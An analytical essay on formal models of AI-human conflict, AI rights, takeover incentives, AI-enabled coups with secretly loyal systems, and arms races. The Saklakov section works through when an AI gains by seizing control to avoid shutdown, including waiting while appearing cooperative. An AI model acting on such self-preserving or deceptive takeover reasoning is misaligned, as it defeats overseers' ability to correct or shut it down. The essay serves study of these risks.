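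Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Humans and AIs could then make many small bargains, in which an AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue.

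Such a bargain is a small prisoner's dilemma if no court will enforce it. In the model, each side gets 3 if both keep their word. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the seller with nothing. The seller can likewise take the money and not deliver, so they don't trade and each gets 1. If courts enforce the contract, cheating brings only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

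Contracts would be useless to an AI that could not also own property and sue. If AIs could not own property, their owners could confiscate whatever the AIs earned. If they could not sue, humans could threaten to destroy them unless they accepted bad terms. Salib and Goldstein compare the risk of confiscation to the Portuguese Inquisition, which took its victims' assets and so had reason to pursue rich merchants. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones.

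One exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can repeat it. After 1,667 exchanges worth 3 to each side, both have earned 5,001, slightly more than a lone attack would have brought. Neither would then gain by attacking a partner it expected to keep trading.

That total passes 5000 only because the model ignores discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but this is true only if the traders are very patient. If a side values each round at 99 per cent of the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of rounds will reach 5000. To pass 5000, each round would have to be worth more than 99.94 per cent of the one before. Sides that traded every day could meet that condition while discounting the future by nearly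 20 per cent a year, but sides that traded once a year would have to value next year's gains almost as much as this year's. A small chance in each round that trade will end for good has the same effect as discounting.

In the model, an attacker also gets 5000 in total however long it has been trading, as if the attack wiped out its earlier profits. In a three-round example in the article's appendix, trade brings each side 4 a round, or 12 in all, and a lone attack brings 10. An AI that traded twice and then attacked would have 18 if it kept its profits, more than the 12 from trading to the end. Only the prospect of future trade restrains an attacker that keeps its profits, so an AI that knew when trade would end would have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein accept that the cooperative outcome requires trade with no fixed end.

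Even on the paper's own figures, the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable, and a side would attack only because it expected the other to. The more valuable trade is, the greater the risk of attack a side can accept and still choose to trade. If trade is worth 6000 to each side, a side should trade as long as it thinks the other is less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, that limit rises to 83 per cent. If trade is worth only 5001, a side should trade only if it is about 99.9 per cent sure the other won't attack.

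Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. Humans could take everything that weak AIs produce, so sharing it with them would be a believable sign of good intentions, because humans would be giving up something they could have kept. Governments might still be tempted to tax rich AIs into poverty. Salib and Goldstein answer that few governments do this to foreign companies, which also cannot vote, because doing so would destroy the gains from trade.

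The rights would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could fine them or bar them from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would use these penalties to stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons and political influence. They would not let AIs copy themselves freely, since the copies could soon outnumber people. They also would not give AIs broad privacy, because it could hide their growing power.

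### Whether people would have anything to sell

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Hindus and Muslims clash less today in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found that about twice as many studies linked trade with peace as found the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could expect to replace everything the other supplied.

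AIs might still buy human work after they become better than humans at every task, because of comparative advantage. In the article's example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. She hires the accountant because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to look after its servers so it could spend its computing power on mathematics.

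The argument depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by hiring people, because they do not need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to maintain the servers itself and, in the words of Salib and Goldstein, "let humans starve in the dark."

Their proposal to give AIs rights, like Goldstein's analysis of war, covers only AIs of roughly human power, though with a wide margin on either side. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. AIs that could win easily and had nothing to gain from people would attack whether or not they had rights. The dangerous case is an AI that starts with moderate power, grows rich through its rights and becomes that strong. Granting rights would then have delayed the war from a time when humans might have won to a time when they could not.

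To counter this, Salib and Goldstein suggest ways to ensure that AIs would risk heavy losses by attacking. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would help. So might a system that crippled the production of advanced AI chips if the machines tried to take over, since the loss would hurt the AIs far more than people. However, the AIs might see either device as preparation for an attack, so humans would need to convince them that it was purely defensive.

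### When an AI gains by seizing control

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) asks when an AI would benefit from ending people's power to switch it off. The model leaves out trade. The AI earns a reward r in every period that it runs, and humans shut it down with probability p in each period. The AI values each period at γ times the one before, where γ is less than 1.

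An AI that cooperates can expect rewards worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). An AI that seizes control at once pays a cost C and misses the current period's reward, but then runs for ever, which is worth γr/(1 − γ). The gain from confrontation is the difference:

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and r = 1, seizing control is worth 99 before subtracting C and cooperating is worth 50.25, so Δ is 48.75 − C. The AI therefore gains by seizing control unless C is at least 48.75, or about 49 periods' worth of reward. For a less patient AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, the threshold falls to 3.74. If γ and p were both 0.5, the AI would lose by seizing control even if C were zero.

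The result depends as much on the risk of shutdown as on patience. If γ stays at 0.99 and p falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the largest loss the AI would accept to gain control falls from 48.75 to about 8. At 0.01 per cent, it would not seize control even if it lost nothing by doing so. An AI that expected people to leave it running would have little reason to fight them, at least in a model where victory brings it only safety from shutdown.

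Saklakov nevertheless concludes that peace is impossible unless Δ is negative. If the AI had anything to gain from a takeover, humans would foresee it and shut the AI down first. But this argument keeps p the same whatever humans decide. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, p would be zero and Δ would be −C − r, which is negative however small C is. So peace could last within the model if the AI believed that humans would keep trusting it. It would have little reason to believe this while companies routinely retire old systems.

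Saklakov also assumes that every takeover succeeds. If an attempt can instead fail and leave the AI with nothing, and C is zero, then with the original figures an attempt is worth 99 times its chance of success. The AI should therefore try only if that chance is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent. If C is 10, the threshold rises to about 61 per cent. If C is zero but the risk of shutdown is only 0.1 per cent, the threshold is 92 per cent.

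Greater patience lowers the chance of success an AI needs before a takeover is worth attempting. With γ = 0.999 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, successfully seizing control is worth 999 and cooperating about 91, so a 10 per cent chance of success is enough. An AI with very long-term goals might therefore attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

An AI that expected its chance of a successful takeover to improve might wait. With the original figures, attempting a takeover now with a 60 per cent chance of success is worth 59.4, while waiting one period for a 90 per cent chance is worth about 88, even allowing for the risk of shutdown in the meantime. While it waited, its behaviour would look just like cooperation. Saklakov's model excludes this possibility because it keeps the chance of success and the cost fixed.

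Saklakov's remedy is an AI that shares human values. The model represents such an AI by making C so large that confrontation is never worthwhile, which assumes the solution without explaining how to achieve it. Checking that a real system has a negative Δ would also be difficult, because it involves finding the AI's best plan in a complex world. Saklakov cites computer science results showing that such problems can be too hard to solve exactly.

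### When AIs no longer need people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, presents a bargaining model of people living alongside an AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, people need leverage to stay as well off as before, either because the AI needs their help or because they can damage it. Mohseni also works out how much leverage they need.

The model measures how much an AI needs people's help by its independence, θ, the fraction of its productivity it would keep if people stopped working for it. This fraction ranges from 0, for an AI that can produce nothing without people, to 1, for an AI that does not need them.

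Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of all resources that people hold and s is how productive those resources are when people use them. Before AI, people held everything and s was 1. To stay as well off as they were then, they need sx = 1, or a share of 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them.

An uncaring AI will leave people more than that share only if

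1/s < (1 − θ) + k

where k is the fraction of the AI's potential output that people could destroy if bargaining failed. With s = 4 and θ = 0.9, people must be able to destroy more than 15 per cent of the output. If the AI is fully independent, they must be able to destroy more than 25 per cent. Otherwise they will be as well off as before only if the AI cares about them.

The AI's overall ability does not appear in the condition, because a more capable AI with the same θ gains proportionally more from human help. But ability does affect k. People who can destroy 30 units of output threaten 30 per cent of an AI economy that produces 100 units, but only 3 per cent of one that produces 1,000.

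People with enough leverage to make a good deal possible may still get a bad one. Suppose that s is 4, the AI depends on people completely, and people need a tenth of all resources to keep working. If they would be worse off without a deal, an AI with all the bargaining power will give them only that tenth, which leaves them with about half the welfare they had before AI.

Mohseni uses this condition against the proposal of Salib and Goldstein. Comparative advantage means that human work adds something to what the AI produces, but the amount may be too small. If it adds 2 per cent and people can do no damage, the AI will give them at most 2 per cent of the resources, which is enough only if s is above 50. Competition between people could reduce their share further, because groups that can supply the same thing undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal.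 Only a group that controlled something irreplaceable, or a coalition that sold its work jointly, could avoid this.

Salib and Goldstein agree that the rights they propose for AIs would do little once trade with people stopped being worthwhile. They differ from Mohseni mainly over how long that would take. Mohseni assumes that AIs will depend less on people as they become more capable, but acknowledges that new kinds of human work might keep appearing.

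### How far shared values could replace leverage, and Barnett's reply

An AI that cared about people would leave them resources without needing anything in return. Mohseni represents this care as the weight the AI gives to human welfare, from 0 for none to 1 for complete alignment. The weight that a fully independent AI must give depends on what it could do with the same resources. If s is 4 and the AI could use all the world's resources to produce one unit of whatever it wants, the weight must be above 0.28. It must be above 0.80 if the AI could produce 10 units, and above 0.97 if it could produce 100. These values depend on the units of measurement, so the trend matters more than the figures. Near-perfect alignment becomes necessary if the AI always has a use for more resources and its productivity grows faster than that of people.

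When there are several AIs, each would prefer that the others provide for humanity. In Mohseni's model, if AIs grow in proportion to what they keep for themselves, a single AI that has its own resources and cares too little about people is enough to reduce human welfare to its pre-AI level or below.

Matthew Barnett is more hopeful in his 2024 essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. As Mohseni reports it, Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. It takes few resources to satisfy people who want only goods to consume, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

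Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from people. Such an AI would leave people no better or worse off. The disagreement is about whether an AI's wants would have a limit, and whether it would want the same things as people. An AI with unlimited uses for land, energy and materials could outbid people for them without violence. Mohseni compares people in that position to the horses and mules of the United States, whose numbers collapsed after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

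Barnett's reply is stronger as an argument against war than as an assurance about human welfare, since horses were displaced without a war. But people who were losing their farmland and power supply might well resist, and an AI that would otherwise have just outbid them might then have a reason to use force. People may also want to keep the ability to correct an AI, which interferes with the AI's goals more than providing food and housing does. Mohseni finds that in that case even an AI with limited goals must care about people to some extent, and must care more if the corrections are likely to work.

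### What the three models share and what drives each result

All three models imply that an AI that cares nothing for people, even if it doesn't hate them, will spare them only while it expects to do better that way. They also imply that neither rights nor trade would restrain an AI that needed nothing from people and could defeat them without losing anything. Salib and Goldstein exclude such an AI from their proposal, Saklakov's model starts with an AI that is certain to win, and Mohseni's describes how AIs might come to need nothing from people.

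In Saklakov's model, an AI's only motive for seizing control is to avoid being shut down, so a right not to be shut down would remove that motive if the AI trusted it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the AI might still have a motive, because the winner also gains the loser's resources. Saklakov's model would better fit an AI that wanted only to finish its work in peace, and Salib and Goldstein's would better fit one that always wanted more computing power.

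Each result depends on assumptions that were not derived from evidence. Salib and Goldstein get mutual attack by assuming that a surprise attack yields more than peace, and lasting trade by assuming that neither side discounts the future much or expects trade to end. Saklakov's AI attacks because it is patient, faces a fixed risk of shutdown and cannot lose. Mohseni's pessimism about trade comes from assuming that AIs grow more independent while the damage people can do shrinks relative to AI output, and the demand for near-perfect alignment comes from assuming that the AIs' wants have no limit.

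Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Researchers could estimate how much of the labour, chips and electricity behind AI still depends on people, but nobody can measure the payoff from a war that has never happened. Mohseni recommends tracking this dependence on people as well as the AIs' abilities.

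## The argument that humans would fight each other over building such machines

People could go to war over human-like machines before any machine was able to fight. The fullest case for this comes from Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent eight years in Japan trying to build an artificial brain. He calls a machine of godlike intelligence an "artilect", short for "artificial intellect". In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he predicted an ideological conflict on a "planetary and military scale" but gave no death toll. By the time of *The Artilect War* (2001), a book-length draft, he expected billions of deaths before 2100.

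### De Garis's argument

De Garis restated the case in a 2008 conference paper, also called *The Artilect War*. Put together, his writings give this argument:

1. Machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than the human brain will become possible this century.
2. They will arrive slowly enough for the public to see them coming and take sides.
3. People will divide into Cosmists, who want to build artilects, Terrans, who want to forbid them, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. Terrans will hate Cyborgs as much as Cosmists.
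4. Nobody can prove that artilects would spare humanity, so Terrans will think it better to kill millions of Cosmists than to risk the lives of billions.
5. Terrans will have to attack before artilects exist, because afterwards they could not win.
6. Cosmists will foresee the attack and arm themselves.
7. A major war with late twenty-first-century weapons will kill billions.

The Terran attack would be a preventive war like the one Butler called for, but against the builders instead of the machines. De Garis called himself a Cosmist at heart and kept building artificial brains while he warned the public about them.

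### Godlike machines and the time to take sides

De Garis estimated that a human brain processes about 10^16 bits a second. He expected engineers to store one bit on each atom by about 2020, which would give a hand-held device about 10^24 bits. If each bit could switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the device would process about 10^39 bits a second. Ordinary memory chips still use far more than one atom per bit. De Garis (2001) conceded in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* that speed is not intelligence. But he was too cautious in thinking that machines would need decades of brain research before they could reason well, since AI systems have learned to do much skilled work without it.

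People could fight over godlike machines even if none are ever built, as long as enough people expect them. A mistaken fear can start a war, so this could happen even if Chris Malcolm was right to dismiss the idea that robots would take over as "silly" in *Why robots won't rule the world* (2000). De Garis had his Terrans argue that the fear is real whether or not it is well founded. Petr Jedlička gives the idea a basis in sociology in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money, and people who expect advanced AI may likewise form coalitions and act before it arrives. Jedlička adds that such opposition can slow or redirect a technology, so early conflict might make a later war less likely.

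The argument depends more on timing than on the size of the numbers. De Garis used "climbing time" for the period between the first signs of real machine intelligence and its explosive growth. He thought that if this period lasted less than about five years, the public would have no time to form camps, and any war would be between humans and machines. He expected it to last at least ten years and probably several decades. If the first signs came with ChatGPT in late 2022, four years have passed, and AI has become a political dispute in far less time than he allowed. A short climbing time would also keep Cosmists from building the space colonies his story relies on.

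### Whether people would form two hostile camps

De Garis used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did. He concluded that such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

The votes are weak evidence for that. People who attend a lecture on artificial brains are not a representative sample of humanity, and raising a hand commits them to nothing. De Garis also noticed that most of his listeners were, like him, strongly drawn to both sides. That suggests people are torn individually more than they are split into two groups, and people so torn are unlikely to kill for either answer. De Garis also didn't consistently predict an even split. Elsewhere in the book he expected most people to side with the Terrans out of fear, and every government to adopt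 Terran policy eventually.

The choice is also less stark than he made it. He wrote that humanity either builds artilects or does not, but in his own story the United Nations limits machine intelligence, and people keep using machines below the limit. Many people could accept such a limit, or a delay, without joining either camp.

Some of his correspondents thought the Cyborgs would prevent the war, because humans and machines would gradually merge. De Garis replied that this would work only if everyone changed at the same rate. He argued that a device the size of a grain of sugar could give its wearer a mind that was almost entirely machine, and that Terrans would fear an enemy they could not recognise. His reply is reasonable for implants that powerful, but nobody has made one, and people have accepted pacemakers and cochlear implants without violence.

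Other writers expected machines to advance without a human war. The British engineer Kevin Warwick argued in 1997 that machines would probably outgrow human control and that people might be unable to stop them. In that case, the Terrans could not win any war they started. J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, argued instead that the machines would bring a utopia. He was debating de Garis in *Debate on AGI* (2009), posted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. De Garis agreed that artificial brains would at first create great wealth, but thought this would only postpone the conflict and give companies and armies more reason to resist a ban.

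### Whether Terrans would attack and Cosmists would arm

Terrans justify killing by comparing the lives it would take with the lives it would save. With 8 billion people alive, killing 5 million would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. But de Garis predicts that the war will kill billions. If it killed 4 billion, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 50 percentage points to save lives on average. Terrans who believed his forecast would have a much weaker reason to start the war.

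He could answer that Terrans care about the survival of the species and its future generations, not only about people now alive. On that view, even a terrible war might be worth fighting if it removed the danger for good. But de Garis doubted that it would. He wrote that after a Terran victory, a new generation of Cosmists would probably try again within a few decades, and that they would eventually win.

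De Garis's war is easier to explain as a misjudgement. In the 2008 version, Terrans plan a worldwide coup and a purge that kills only millions, and don't expect an armed reply. In the 2001 version, a few hundred Cosmists move to an asteroid, disguised as a mining company or a religious order, and secretly develop a weapon such as a plague of microscopic robots. The weapon cannot deter the Terrans while it is secret. Once the Cosmists reveal it, the two sides are in a position he compares to the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union, which did not end in nuclear war.

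Separating the two sides might also prevent a war. De Garis suggested in 1990 that Cosmists could build their machines on a distant planet, though he worried that the machines might come back. By 1997 he expected Terrans to hunt down anyone who left. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, contrasted this with the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that machines in space would leave Earth alone for some time.

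De Garis considered eight ways humanity might escape catastrophe, including a quick Terran victory, the disappearance of Cosmism, everyone becoming a Cyborg, and artilects leaving the solar system or being destroyed by more advanced ones from elsewhere. He found none likely enough. His list does not include a negotiated agreement that both sides could check, although bargaining theory suggests looking for one first.

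De Garis discussed a ban but thought it would fail because people might one day build artilects in their basements. Governments would then need to spy on private homes, and Cosmists would flee to countries with lax policing. The most capable AI systems of 2026 need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a basement laboratory. Inspectors could enforce a limit on such sites without killing anybody if rival states agreed to it. His objection would apply again if the same abilities later ran on cheap hardware.

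De Garis also had to answer the charge that his warnings might bring the war closer. He admitted that a war between humans could do almost as much damage as the artilects, but thought humanity was more likely to survive it.

### How the death toll reaches billions

De Garis graphed deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extended the curve to the late twenty-first century and arrived at billions of deaths, which he called "gigadeath".

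He gave no equation, but steady exponential growth produces a figure of that size. If deaths rose from 1 million in 1810 to 50 million in 1942, they grew by about 3 per cent a year. At that rate they would reach about 4 billion in 2090. If the Second World War killed 100 million instead of 50 million, the same method gives about 17 billion, far more people than demographers expect to be alive then.

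The forecast depends heavily on its starting point. Historians usually put deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. Using 5 million instead of 1 million cuts the lower forecast from 4 billion to about 660 million. The graph omits the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, a Chinese civil war that killed at least 20 million people by most estimates, about as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. It also stops in 1945. No war since then has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, so a curve that included later decades would not keep rising.

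In his 2001 essay, de Garis extrapolated instead from the roughly 200 million people who died for political reasons in the twentieth century. He raised that number to about 300 million in his 2008 paper. Both totals cover a hundred years and include purges and genocides, so they are a poor guide to the death toll of a single war.

Nuclear weapons are a better reason than the graph to take the figure seriously, since large arsenals could already kill an enormous number of people in a war over anything. But they don't make a war over AI more likely. De Garis himself compared the question of artilects to that of who should own capital, which divided the world in the twentieth century. That dispute fed civil wars and proxy wars that killed millions, but the two most heavily armed states avoided fighting each other directly.

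### What research on civil wars implies

De Garis explains why two groups might hate each other, but research on civil war suggests that hatred is much more common than war. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They found that ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war than other countries with similar incomes. They argued that grievances are too common to explain why only some countries have civil wars.

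Fearon and Laitin looked instead at conditions that help small bands of guerrillas survive. Civil wars began more often in countries that were poor, politically unstable or populous, or had mountains where rebels could hide. They read poverty mainly as a sign of a weak state, whose police and soldiers either cannot find rebels or drive villagers to join them. They estimated that a country poorer than 90 per cent of the others had about an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 11 per cent for a country with a middling income and 1 per cent for one richer than 95 per cent of the others.

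The states that build the most capable AI are mostly wealthy or have strong security forces, so a revolt over AI would begin where revolts seldom succeed. Its likely supporters live in cities, where cameras and police are close by. Poorer states have the conditions for an insurgency but few data centres or AI companies to fight over. However, a large loss of jobs or tax revenue could weaken a rich state, and rebels with cheap drones might depend less on rough terrain than the guerrillas of the last century did. In Fearon and Laitin's evidence, many insurgencies had only a few hundred or a few thousand active fighters, so a civil war over AI would not need half the population on each side.

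Fearon and Laitin counted a conflict as a civil war only if at least 100 people died on each side, to exclude massacres of people who could not fight back. By that rule, a Terran purge that met little resistance would be mass murder but not a civil war, so whether a civil war would occur depends partly on whether Cosmists could arm themselves.

Other scholars think Fearon and Laitin dismissed grievance too quickly, because a country's diversity is a poor measure of how it treats its minorities. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min, 2010) recorded which ethnic groups had a share of government power. Groups shut out of power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost it. *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Gleditsch, 2011) found that groups much poorer or much richer than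 the national average were also more likely to fight.

Parts of de Garis's story fit these findings. Cosmists under a ban would be a rich group that had just lost its influence, and he imagines governments dismissing them from universities and spying on them at home. Workers displaced by AI would lose income and political influence. But an ethnic group usually has its own families, neighbourhoods and organisations, through which rebels can recruit and punish informers. People who share an opinion about AI have few such ties, and they can change their minds or keep quiet. Rich Cosmists could also move abroad. Individuals have attacked AI firms on their own, but a civil war requires organisation.

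Ideas have divided countries in war before, as in Russia after 1917 and Spain in 1936. In both, the rival programmes were tied to land, class and religion. A dispute over AI would be most dangerous if it followed a division of that kind, for instance if job losses fell mainly on one region or if one political party became identified with support for the machines. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew de Garis slightly, doubted that there would be another world war and suspected that any such war would centre on religion, money and national pride. De Garis's own account partly supports him, since Japan resists a ban because it wants to protect its standard of living, and the American and Chinese armies keep building the machines because neither trusts the other.

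### AIs as a subordinated group inside a state

AI systems might themselves start a war within a state, as in the guerrilla campaign that Goldstein imagines. He points out that most wars today are civil wars, which also cause most war deaths, and compares humans and enslaved AIs to two ethnic groups in one country. He cites Fearon and Laitin for the view that the danger is greatest in weak states.

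By Cederman and colleagues' measures, the AIs would be almost completely excluded, since they could neither hold office nor own anything. But they would not have lost any power they once had, and losing power is the experience most closely tied to rebellion. The comparison also assumes that AIs would object to their position, as people do. An AI might instead resist only when its owner blocked a particular goal.

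Weak states would be a poor base for such a revolt. Guerrillas can live off the countryside, but advanced AI systems need chips, electricity and cooling, which weak states supply badly. Software would be more likely to hide in stolen computing accounts and on servers in countries that don't cooperate with the police. A state fighting AIs could also examine a suspect's internal workings, retrain it, or test thousands of copies to learn how the rest would behave, which no government can do to a human minority. Those advantages would shrink if the state relied on other AIs to do the examining.

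Such an uprising would also be a civil war if people fought on both sides, and de Garis gives a reason they might. When a correspondent proposed destroying any artilect that recognised itself in a mirror, de Garis answered that many Cosmists would regard this as murder. Human sympathisers could give AIs what they lack, including hiding places, legal ownership of computers and people to repair them. But nobody has shown that sympathy for AIs would lead many people to fight.

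### Small groups that use AI to seize power

AI could also set off a civil war while obeying orders perfectly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes the danger. Until now, anyone seizing a state has needed help from many people, such as soldiers to control the streets and officials to keep the government running. These people can refuse, and their refusal has protected many countries. If AI systems did the same work, a handful of leaders could seize power without those people.

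Davidson and colleagues see three ways this could happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could build AI systems openly loyal to one person, which put that person's orders above the law. Someone with access to the training process could give systems a secret loyalty, which would spread as armies and ministries adopted them. Or a small group could keep for itself AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers.

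Each route has obstacles. An army would have to hand over a large part of its force to AI. It could also buy its systems from several suppliers so that no single one controlled them all. A secret loyalty would have to remain undetected through testing and survive later retraining. A lead in capability might not last long enough to be turned into weapons and control of territory, especially if rival companies were only months behind. These obstacles are smaller if governments automate quickly for fear of falling behind other states.

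A coup that succeeded at once might cause few deaths. Civil war is more likely when a coup only partly succeeds. In July 1936 rebel officers took only part of Spain, and nearly three years of fighting followed. Most coups end much sooner. Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. AI-controlled forces might not do the same. If an army split and each side had AI systems that obeyed its own commander, the two sides could keep fighting after human soldiers would have changed sides.

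This complicates Forethought's proposal to share powerful AI capabilities among several institutions so that none can overwhelm the rest. Davidson and colleagues also want AI developers to make their systems refuse to assist a coup, and independent auditors to look for secret loyalties. Sharing capabilities makes a coup less likely to succeed and so should discourage attempts. But if someone tried anyway, the country would have several well-armed sides, and the attempt could turn into a long war.

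## Arms races between states: the models and the historical record

Governments might go to war over AI long before any machine could fight for itself. A state that expected AI to give a rival lasting superiority would have a motive for preventive war. Even a state that only wanted to be safe might make war more likely by trying to keep up.

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for this problem, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Robert Jervis added in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Neighbours find a fortress reassuring because it can't be used to invade them. AI offers little such reassurance, since a data centre used to design vaccines could later be used to plan a cyberattack and would look the same from outside.

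### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the resulting spiral with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. How strongly each state reacts to the other's weapons is measured by k and l, and how much the expense of its own weapons restrains it is measured by a and b. The terms g and h represent grievances and ambitions, and are negative if the two states are on good terms. The race settles down only if restraint outweighs reaction, which means that ab is greater than kl.

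Suppose k and l are 1, a and b are 2, and g and h are 10. Then ab is 4 and kl is 1. If both states start with no arms, each has about 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three, and levels off at 10. If k and l are 2 and a and b are 1 instead, each state has about 17 units after one year, 191 after three and 1,474 after five, and the equations set no upper limit.

An unstable pair can also disarm. If the same two states were on good terms, with g and h at −10, they would stay at 10 units each only if perfectly balanced. If they started with 11 each, they would arm without limit, but with 9 each they would have no weapons left in a little over two years. A small change at the right moment could therefore determine whether they arm or disarm.

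Richardson thought Europe before 1914 had been unstable in this way. The combined military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and each yearly increase was larger than the last. The increases fitted his equations closely, and the fit implied that spending would have fallen if it had started below about £194 million. But he had only four increases to fit, and many other curves would pass near four points.

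The equations also describe only how weapons accumulate, so Richardson had to assume separately that an unlimited race ends in fighting. The two states in the model do not plan ahead or negotiate. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

Applying the model to AI suggests a new reason for concern. AI earns money, which battleships did not, so the cost of racing holds a state back less. Shortages of chips and electricity still limit how fast both sides can build.

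### The naval race, the nuclear race and strikes on reactors

Under naval laws passed in 1898 and 1900, Germany set out to build a fleet that could threaten Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made earlier ones obsolete. Most of Britain's lead was in older ships, so the new design gave Germany a chance to catch up. In 1909 Britain approved eight of the new ships because it feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted. Germany completed its ships more slowly than Britain had feared.

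By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, against about 17 for Germany, which had been moving money to its army since 1912. The naval race had eased before the war began over the Balkans. It still mattered because it had pushed Britain towards France and Russia, but the race on land had a more direct effect. Russia was due to finish a large expansion of its army by about 1917, and German generals argued for fighting before then. In December 1912 their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better".

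The nuclear arms race was much larger and did not end in war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile at about 40,000 in 1986. But there were near-misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

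Forty years without a nuclear war make it unlikely that the annual risk was very high, but they don't show whether it was moderate or tiny. If the chance of war had been 2 per cent every year, the two sides would still have had a 45 per cent chance of getting through forty years without one. At 5 per cent a year, their chance would have been 13 per cent.

States have also attacked, or considered attacking, a rival's weapons programme before it could produce a bomb. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had built for Iraq near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate at the time.

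The raid removed a reactor, but its success is disputed. Historians who have studied Iraqi records and interviews, among them Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argue that it turned a hesitant effort into a secret and much larger weapons programme, which lasted until the Gulf War of 1991. Software sabotage has a similar record. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 without starting a war, but Iran replaced them. When Israel openly bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, twelve days of missile and air attacks followed.

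None of the targets in these attacks had nuclear weapons. China had none in 1964 either, and the United States still held back. These cases suggest that states will sometimes strike a weaker rival's programme, but they are poor evidence that either the United States or China would strike the other's.

### Do arms races precede wars?

Political scientists have compared large numbers of disputes to test whether arms races make war more likely in general, since individual cases can't show this. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl recounted in 1983 with different rules and found a far weaker connection.

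| | Disputes after an arms race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallace (1979)** | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| **Diehl (1983)** | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

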